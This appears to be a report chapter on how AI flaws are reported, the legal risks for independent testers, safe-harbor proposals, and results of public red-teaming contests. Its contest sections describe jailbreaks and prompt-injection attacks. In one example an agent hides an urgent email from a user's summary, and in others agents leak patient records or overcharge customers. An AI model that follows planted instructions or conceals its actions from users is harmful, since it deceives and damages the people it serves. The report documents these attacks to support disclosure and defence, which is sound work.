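A finder may not know which company to approach. Many products run on a model that another company built, so a fault in a shopping assistant may lie in a model that the shop can't change. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors either forward such reports or name the models they use and link to the model developer's policy.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for their FLARE-AI study to see how well the forms handle this. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to incident databases, government bodies and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe, between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them tried out early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

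The study identifies five problems that a better system would have to solve. Finders don't know which channels exist, and many AI researchers didn't know about even OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The systems differ in what they accept and in the terms they use for it. Their forms often burden finders yet leave out details that developers need. Recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected companies. Only one of the 12 systems gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for a finder even to possess.

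The third problem is hard to solve because finders want a short form, while developers want to know which version of the model was involved and how the finder accessed it. Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside Cursor. Some useful facts, such as the number of people harmed, aren't available when the first report is submitted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests making such questions optional or leaving them for a later submission. Finders can easily say whether the flaw is already public, and recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for it.

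Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity can protect a finder from retaliation, such as the loss of an account, but the developer then can't ask for missing details or agree on a publication date with the finder. Anonymity may also protect finders less than they expect. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a better way to identify the session in which a flaw appeared. A finder who identifies the session, or perhaps just quotes an unusual prompt exactly, may reveal their account to the company.

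### Three proposals for a common system

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which has the same title as Longpre's talk. The paper had 34 authors from universities, nonprofits, bounty platforms and companies including Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel set out the paper's three proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The first is that finders should use a standard flaw report and follow a checklist for testing in good faith. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw lies in the model's output, the report would also state how often the bad output appears, so that a developer could tell a jailbreak that works nine times in ten from one that worked once. Some evaluators have written their own rules. Transluce, an independent evaluator,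 commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warn developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by whether a specific technical fix exists. The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so Transluce is more hopeful than Google that at least the most serious jailbreaks can be fixed.

Under the second proposal, developers would run programs that accept reports of safety flaws as well as security vulnerabilities, allow anonymous reports, publish rules for testers and offer a safe harbor to those who follow them. Many companies currently offer only an email address, so people who report a flaw can't follow what happens next. HackerOne has offered its customers a ready-made safe harbor for AI research since January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). It covers only systems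 that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone testing the same jailbreak on three companies' chatbots would be fully covered only if all three had adopted it.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for transferable flaws. It would receive standard reports and send them to the model's developer, the companies that build on the model, the sites that host it and, where appropriate, government agencies. It would also decide how long everyone should wait before disclosing a sensitive flaw publicly, and handle requests for more time. Waiting matters more for transferable flaws than for ordinary ones because a company that announces a fix may reveal the same weakness in a competitor's product.

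### One jailbreak and three developers

Under the arrangements that the two studies recorded, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that makes the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write convincing extortion letters would have to describe the same evidence three times, in different terms, to report it to all three companies. OpenAI's bounty form requires only four answers, but the program excludes most problems with model behavior. She would therefore use OpenAI's form for reporting content, which requires six to nine answers and doesn't let her stay anonymous. Anthropic's form requires five answers and lets her stay anonymous. Google's reward program covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that it defines, and sends complaints about content to another channel.

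A researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models also has to wait for all three to fix it before she publishes. If Anthropic blocks it after a month and OpenAI needs four months, publishing after the first fix would give extortionists a method that still works on ChatGPT. If she gives up after submitting the first form, the other two companies may never learn of the flaw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that NVIDIA's safety framework provides for notifying other developers of severe hazards through its security bulletin, but this is a statement of intent.

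She could go to CERT/CC, which takes reports about any company's system, but few AI researchers know about it, and its form requires 13 answers. It handles vulnerabilities, so it might consider extortion letters outside its scope.

With FLARE-AI she fills in one form. The first questions are whether anyone has already suffered harm, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory, though she can complete up to 30. She names the three chatbots, and the tool suggests their developers, CERT/CC and some incident databases as recipients. She removes any she doesn't want and either sends the report or downloads it to send herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of unrepaired flaws.

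If CERT/CC takes up the report, it can contact all three companies, publish a notice and assign the flaw an entry in the standard catalog of vulnerabilities, as Carnegie Mellon University explained. This is close to what the proposed coordination center would do, at least for flaws that CERT/CC accepts. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but it can't make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do the same. A company that considers jailbreaks normal behavior can still reject a report of one, even if it is well organized.

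### Adoption and what happens to reports

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on July 1, 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and the team was still building connections to others. The researcher with the extortion jailbreak might then have had to send the downloaded report to some of the companies herself. Neither Zhu and her co-authors nor Carnegie Mellon University said how many reports had been filed.

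El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reported in July that specialists expected it to be hard to filter out irrelevant reports and to win the backing of bodies with enough authority to confirm cases. It also described a US bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database. In August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, presented SAFE, a separate platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Unless these systems exchange reports, each one adds another place where someone who finds a problem might have to report it.

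A better reporting channel also helps only if someone reads the reports. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that people who find a flaw currently either email the developer and never hear of it again or shame the company on social media. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Boucher and his co-authors reported the same weakness to the makers of several commercial language systems. They received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the weakness at the time.

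Policy texts can't show how common this is. Piao and colleagues recorded how many vendors promise to respond by a certain time, but not how many keep the promise. Companies may do more or less than their policies suggest. Cursor, for example, patched a kind of flaw that its policy never mentions. Apple, after receiving many worthless AI-written reports, limited how many each researcher could submit. The Italian company Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS and couldn't report it, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple contacted Bynario later. This was an ordinary software flaw, not an AI flaw, and Apple had an established bounty program.

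To measure what happens to reports, researchers would need records of when each one arrived, when the company replied, what it decided and when it repaired the fault. They have some of these records for ordinary software. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which companies had judged 8,542, or 86%, to be valid. Invalid reports may be less likely to become public, so the share among all reports may be lower. Neither Piao's team nor Longpre's had comparable records for AI flaws, so neither could estimate how often a report leads to a repair.

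## The legal exposure of independent researchers

Researchers can get into legal trouble before they have a flaw to report. Suppose a graduate student in the United States subscribes to a chatbot and, without asking the company that runs it, checks whether it gives landlords worse advice about applicants with foreign-sounding names. She sends it a thousand pairs of questions that differ only in the name. When the chatbot refuses to rank applicants, she uses jailbreaks to get an answer. The company closes her account, and she opens another.

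The student has probably broken her contract with the company, though she hasn't stolen any data or harmed any tenant. Whether she has also broken anti-hacking or copyright law depends on how courts apply two federal statutes from 1986 and 1998, which predate chatbot subscriptions.

### Contract terms and account suspension

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbid users from bypassing its safety measures or its limits on how fast they can send requests. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids using jailbreaks to obtain harmful output without prior authorization. A researcher could ask Anthropic first, but then the company would know what she was testing and could refuse.

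A company that sued a researcher for breach of contract would have to prove a loss, and a few thousand questions from a paying customer cost it very little. Suspending her account is much easier because it doesn't require going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. Tim Boucher, who studies online trust and safety, wrote in support of legal protection and said that a service had banned him for this kind of testing.

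A company may ban a researcher by mistake, without meaning to silence a critic. Software that detects misuse processes the prompts but has no record of the reason for them, and a researcher's jailbreak can look exactly like a fraudster's. Even so, the ban prevents the researcher from finishing her test, or repeating it when the company says it has fixed the problem.

Companies have also described breaches of their terms as hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that *The New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. OpenAI was referring to prompts that got ChatGPT to reproduce the newspaper's articles. Unlike a large newspaper, a graduate student probably can't afford to argue the point in court.

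### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under the CFAA, but usually only if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because people exceed authorized access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The majority worried that the government's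 broader reading would make it a crime to break a website's terms of use.

A federal court in Washington had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr*. The researchers in that case wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, which is close to what the student is doing.

After *Van Buren*, the student's ordinary questions look safe because her subscription entitles her to send questions and read the answers. It is less clear whether her jailbreaks are safe, because a court could treat a refusal either as a barrier to access or as one of the answers the product gives. The Supreme Court also left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether contract terms can too. If a jailbreak made the chatbot display another customer's conversation, the case against her would be much stronger, because she would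 have obtained data she had no right to see.

Opening a second account may be riskier than the jailbreaks. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA. But it ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The student could argue that an automated suspension is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, but she would know that the company had withdrawn her permission.

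In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system safer or more secure. The student might not qualify, because biased advice to landlords isn't obviously a security flaw. Under the policy, breaking ordinary terms of service also shouldn't lead to federal charges, which helps her more. But the department can change its policy, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and companies can still sue. In 2024 the department said it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

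### Copyright law and the 2024 request for an exemption

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had in mind digital locks that prevent people from copying films and software. But a chatbot also runs on copyrighted software, so researchers worried that courts would treat its safeguards the same way.

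A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. If the court counted 1,000 jailbreak prompts as separate acts, a researcher would owe at least $200,000.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. An exemption already covers good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023).

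Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department wrote in support of Weiss's request. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, also supported it and met Copyright Office staff in August 2024 with Klyman and Longpre, who represented a group of academics. The council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the council, Klyman and Longpre wanted the exemption to cover trustworthiness research in general, not just security or safety.

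The Librarian of Congress rejected the request in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright law, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns" (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). She was right about account suspensions, because the company could have closed the student's account even with an exemption in place.

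The Copyright Office also gave researchers some of what they wanted. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office said that three common methods don't violate section 1201 on their own: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. That covers everything the student did. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's analysis, had represented the Hacking Policy Council at the August meeting, so he was describing the result of his own campaign. But he and his co-author stressed that the researchers had not won an exemption.

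If a company sued, the student could cite the Copyright Office's view, but a court could disagree with it, whereas an exemption would have protected her by law. The Copyright Office's view also doesn't cover every method. If she wanted to test a model that a phone maker stores encrypted on its phones, breaking the encryption to look for security flaws might fall under the existing exemption, but breaking it to look for bias probably wouldn't. Nor does the Copyright Office's view affect the CFAA, so opening a second account may be lawful under copyright law but risky under the CFAA.

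The next rulemaking has begun. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would consider ten classes of exemption, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's overview doesn't specify whether AI research is among them. Comments are due between December 7, 2026 and March 22, 2027, and the resulting exemptions would run from October 2027. Blaze and Bellovin's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked the Office to renew the security research exemption. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should last until 2030.

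### Material that is illegal to possess

A researcher's motive can decide whether the Justice Department brings hacking charges, but it is no defense to possessing child sexual abuse images. US federal law covers computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and has no exception for research. If the student tested whether an image generator would produce such pictures, each success would put illegal material on her computer.

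Prosecutors have to prove that a researcher knew what she had, so this isn't quite strict liability, though people sometimes call it that. Her reason for having it doesn't matter. A narrow defense covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but anyone measuring how often a generator fails would soon exceed that number.

Some researchers use indirect methods. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse images, and child-protection organizations with the legal authority to view the material confirmed matches. This method can find known images in a dataset, but it can't recognize new images that a model produces.

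In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test models for this risk. An independent researcher who ran such tests without authorization would still be committing a crime.

In Britain it is an offense to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include bomb-making instructions that a chatbot wrote during a test. People with a reasonable excuse have a defense, and the statute lists academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. A university researcher could rely on that wording, but a hobbyist would have to persuade a court that testing chatbots is also a reasonable excuse.

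### Reform in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data without authorization. It has no defense for research in the public interest, so a British tester would have to argue that her subscription to an AI service authorized her testing.

The government has promised to change this. On December 3, 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities if they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. In February 2026 two members of Parliament proposed clauses requiring the government to conduct reviews of the Act, one of which would have considered a defense for vulnerability research. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* reports that they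 withdrew the clauses after ministers gave assurances. In May the government said it would put the reform in its National Security Bill.

The defense may not help many people who test AI. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for. Jarvis's pledge was about vulnerabilities, so a test for biased advice might fall outside it, as it might fall outside the US policy. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that the 1990 Act's broad ban on unauthorized access wasn't designed with automated scanning or red teaming by AI agents in mind.

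A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize unauthorized access that breaches a security measure, except in minor cases. Protection for researchers varies by country. In December 2025, Portugal exempted security researchers who look only for vulnerabilities, report them promptly and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. Latvia's consultation on a safe harbor for researchers ran until August 28, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

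The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, protects more than security research. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing their models and publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure and not misusing user data. However, the promise is part of a scheme in which evaluators apply to the developer for access, so it may not protect someone who only buys a subscription.

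### The proposal for two safe harbors

In their March 2024 paper on a safe harbor for AI evaluation, Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed a way to protect researchers without waiting for new laws. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspension.

The legal safe harbor would cover good-faith research into safety, security or trustworthiness. Researchers would have to follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, which means testing only what the rules allow, not harming users or exposing their data, and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing. A company's judgment of who had acted in good faith would also be open to challenge, because otherwise the company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

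The technical safe harbor is harder to carry out because the company has to know which accounts not to suspend. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organizations, such as universities or nonprofits, could review applications and vouch for researchers in advance, which would give the company less opportunity to favor people it knew or expected to be friendly. Researchers who lost their accounts anyway would have a transparent way to appeal.

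Under this system, the student's university could review her plan and give the developer her account details before the test. If she hadn't registered, she could appeal against the suspension afterwards and show her list of questions, her results and her plan for reporting them.

More than 350 people, including AI researchers, lawyers and journalists, signed an open letter asking companies to adopt these protections. The letter shows that many people in the field wanted the protections, but it doesn't measure how much research their absence had prevented.

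### Objections to the technical safe harbor

Developers might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. If a company caught a fraudster using a chatbot to write extortion letters, he could say that he was testing it. The legal safe harbor would give him little help because he would have to show that he had followed the rules, and using the letters on real victims would break them. Someone planning fraud is also unlikely to care much about the terms of service, so strict terms mainly discourage people who want to obey them.

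The technical safe harbor carries more risk because the company has to leave an account open while the person is still testing. A dishonest researcher, or someone who has stolen a researcher's password, could use that time to collect harmful material. The extra danger is small for extortion letters, but if a jailbreak produced instructions for making a weapon, the person would still have them after the account was suspended. A developer could reasonably vet researchers more strictly for weapons tests than for the student's study of bias.

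Vetting also costs money. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate everyone who claims to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues would move most of that work to outside organizations, some of which already review research plans, but someone would still have to pay for it. A system run by universities might also exclude people who don't work at one, such as the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. Appeals are a cheaper way to include them because the reviewer only considers people whose accounts the company has closed.

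Companies might also object that they would lose control over their safeguards, since suspending accounts is one way they stop attacks. Under the proposal, a developer would lose only the power to suspend approved researchers who were following the rules. It could still block harmful answers, fix flaws that researchers find, and close any account that no reviewer had approved. An independent reviewer might approve someone the company would have rejected, but independent review is meant to allow this, because developers who choose all their own testers can avoid those most likely to publish unwelcome results.

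### What companies have adopted

Companies have been more willing to promise not to sue than to give up control over accounts. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that other companies can adopt. It builds on HackerOne's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers security research on ordinary software. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it also builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. The new statement extends similar protection to research on AI safety and unintended behavior, so it could cover the student's test if the chatbot's developer adopted it.

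HackerOne argues that safe harbor statements also protect the companies that issue them. According to its *Safe Harbor FAQ*, saying in advance that research is authorized may help a company show that a researcher's access wasn't a data breach under privacy laws. HackerOne benefits when more companies invite outsiders to test their systems, because it sells services to those companies.

Companies and researchers can still disagree about who acted in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion, advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and refers both sides to common security practice when they disagree. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but people who test chatbots for bias have far fewer agreed rules.

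Other policies are narrower. IBM (2025) protects testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", wording very close to the Justice Department's, so the student would have to argue that bias counts as one. OpenAI welcomes reports from "hackers acting in good faith" and directs them to its bug bounty, but that program excludes most problems with model behavior.

Piao and colleagues found that 67% of vendor policies that mention AI have a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of other policies. A clause normally protects only research that follows the rest of the policy, and few policies accept reports of jailbreaks, so a company can have a safe harbor that doesn't protect someone testing for jailbreaks. Companies with experienced security teams may also be more likely both to mention AI in their policies and to protect researchers, so the gap doesn't mean that adding AI to a policy leads companies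 to protect researchers.

### Why a promise protects only against the company that makes it

A company can give up only its own right to sue. Prosecutors act for the public and can bring charges even if the company objects. The table shows what a promise from the chatbot's developer would change for the student.

| Who could act | Grounds | Effect of the developer's promise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Breach of its terms, leading to suspension | A technical safe harbor rules it out |
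| The developer | Contract, anti-hacking or copyright claims | A legal safe harbor rules them out |
| Another company whose system the test reaches | The same kinds of claim | Usually none |
| Prosecutors | Unauthorized access | Doesn't stop them, but can weaken their case |
| Prosecutors | Possession of child sexual abuse images | None |

A company's promise that "we will not sue you" leaves open whether a researcher had permission to run her tests, while "we authorize this research" gives her that permission. The difference matters for hacking charges because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies only to people who lack authorization or exceed it. A prosecutor could still argue that she went beyond what the company authorized, but would have to account for the company's invitation to test its system. The company cannot authorize her to possess child sexual abuse images,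 because that crime doesn't depend on its permission.

Many chatbots involve more than one company. Suppose the student tests an assistant on a rental website that runs on OpenAI's model. If the website's owner adopts HackerOne's statement, it can authorize her to test the assistant on its site, but OpenAI could still object to the jailbreaks, so she would need permission from both companies. If her test damaged someone else's system, that system's owner could seek compensation whatever the two companies had promised. If someone else sues a researcher, HackerOne's standard wording for security research commits the company that adopted it to making it known that the research was in good faith. That could help the student's defense, but it doesn't require the company to pay her lawyer.

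## What public red-teaming competitions found

People who enter a red-teaming competition have the organizer's permission to attack the targets as long as they follow the rules, while a graduate student who tests a chatbot on her own has to worry about permission. Competitions are also the closest thing to a controlled test of what a crowd can find, but they aren't experiments, because organizers rarely choose who enters, and entrants decide which targets to attack and how long to keep trying.

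### Twitter's bias bounty

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed bug bounties for AI systems, to give outsiders a formal way to raise concerns about a particular system. Twitter held a bounty contest for finding bias in the summer of 2021. Rumman Chowdhury, who then worked at Twitter and later headed Humane Intelligence, helped lead the contest.

The target was the model that chose how Twitter cropped photos. Users had complained in October 2020 that it treated people unequally, and Twitter's staff studied it and agreed. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones in May 2021, so it was already retiring the model when the contest opened on July 30. Entrants received the model and its code. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* asked them for quantitative and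 qualitative evidence, which a panel of four scored against a published rubric. About ten days later Twitter announced the winners, who shared $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021).

The staff study had found that the model favored women and people with lighter skin. The entry that won the $3,500 first prize showed that it also favored slimmer people (DesignTAXI, *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*). Other entrants found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people and preferred Latin script to Arabic. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested photos of homes and possessions from households with different incomes and found that the model favored cheap rooms but expensive objects. These findings are good evidence that outsiders look for things that staff don't, since both groups had the same model and the entrants had much less time.

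The contest had less effect on the product. Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* reported that, according to a Twitter spokesperson, the company had mostly stopped using the model, but Twitter had begun phasing it out before anyone entered. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter had little to lose from bad news about a model it was dropping, and it might have been less welcoming to similar findings about the model that ranks posts.

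### Two events at DEF CON

In August 2023, Chowdhury's nonprofit helped run a much larger event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied language models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023), a White House official, called it the first public assessment of its kind. In total, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days, according to the organizers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. KQED reported that entrants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

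Contestants sent in 2,702 submissions. According to ITPro Today's summary, the organizers' report found that the chatbots of the time were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. The contest format may have exaggerated the difference, because contestants racing for points could prove an inaccuracy with one wrong date but had little time to compare the many answers usually needed to prove bias.

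The report's authors included employees of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest. They said they had worked independently, and they gave an advance copy to the companies, government bodies and civil society groups involved for review, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

The 2024 event had a single developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which had to respond to each report. It entered its open model OLMo with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful exchanges. One of the winners explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the aim was to get beyond one-off jailbreaks and find flaws that the model card didn't mention. In *To Err is AI*, the institute's staff and their partners (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) described how they wrote a model card with deliberately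 unachievable claims and judged each report on whether the problem mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. In two days, 495 entrants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

The judges had to change the rules on the first day. Many entrants knew software security, where one working example can prove a vulnerability, so they submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The judges rejected most of these because any language model fails some of the time. To keep entrants motivated, the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single examples and kept the $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. Entrants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, and by the evening the judges had stopped paying the $50 prize for them. A security engineer who had disliked both the early rejections and the later change went on to show that he could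 get past the filter systematically, and he left with $2,350.

Another entrant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card could be read as promising legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The institute changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. This seems optimistic, because lawyers who don't check their citations probably won't read the model card.

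The reports also revealed that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Some jailbreaks therefore succeeded because of how the two parts worked together, and testing either one alone would have missed them.

### Contests on AI agents

By 2025 developers were selling agents, which use software tools to act on a user's behalf, and the largest contests began to target them. From March 8 to April 6 that year, Gray Swan and AISI held a contest on agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, entrants had to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to make an agent selling insulin charge at least $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35. Software judged each submission first, and AISI staff reviewed appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues,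 2025) reports the results.

The most informative contest results published in 2026 come from Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, whose first round took place in late 2025. An attack normally counted only if the agent obeyed the entrant's hidden instructions and its reply gave the user no hint of it. For example, when a user asks for urgent emails, an attack might make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

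The table compares the two contests. The 2025 success rates come from Gray Swan (2025). Developers have since replaced most of the models.

| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
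| Lowest success rate against a model | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate against a model | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

In the spring contest, every model failed in every scenario. The five leading entrants tied at 924 different breaks and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is exactly 44 scenarios times 21 models, they had probably broken nearly every combination, so their scores don't show how much more they could have found.

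The models differed more clearly in the prompt injection contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attack success rates fell slightly as models' scores on a science test rose, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

The fall in the lowest rate from 1.47% to 0.5% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks were different. Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives a better comparison. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks had already succeeded against it. But those were at most about 14% of the set, and even if all of them had worked again,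 the rate for the rest would still be about 36%.

Results from July 2026 suggest that some developers have improved greatly since then. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a fixed test in which FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak methods on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered requests about weapons and hacking, not the hijacking of agents. Competitors with several weeks and a prize to win might also find new methods, which this test did not try.

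### What a success rate means

Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a 0.5% success rate leaves some risk. If each try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 139 tries for a 50% chance of getting through at a success rate of 0.5%, and eight tries at 8.5%. In practice, the chances vary with the attacker's goal. Nobody got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so an attacker with one of those goals might have failed however long they kept trying.

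The success rate also depends on what the organizers count as an attempt. In the prompt injection contest, entrants could see how the agent reacted before submitting an attack for judging. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks. For the spring contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7%, but no model in Gray Swan's table failed more than 6.49% of the time. The gap presumably comes from different ways of counting attempts.

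The same behavior can also count as a success or a failure depending on how it is judged. In most scenarios of the prompt injection contest, a program checked what the agent had done and an AI model scored its reply to the user from 0 to 10, with 7 as the threshold. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold based on earlier contests and didn't tune it to this one. They judged each attempt once, and many attacks that had worked failed when the team reran them.

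Entrants don't spread their effort evenly. At DEF CON in 2024, most of them attacked the content filter, which was familiar, and left many of the model card's other claims alone. How far people go for easy targets seems to depend on the scoring. In the spring contest, which rewarded different breaks, the most robust model received about 110,000 attempts and the least robust about 76,000, probably because people had finished with the easier models. In the prompt injection contest, the least robust model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received more attempts (19,600) than the most robust, Claude Opus 4.5 (12,000). Organizers hid the models' names in both contests. Microsoft ran a smaller prompt injection contest with $10,000 in prizes and gave extra points for levels that few teams had solved, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025).

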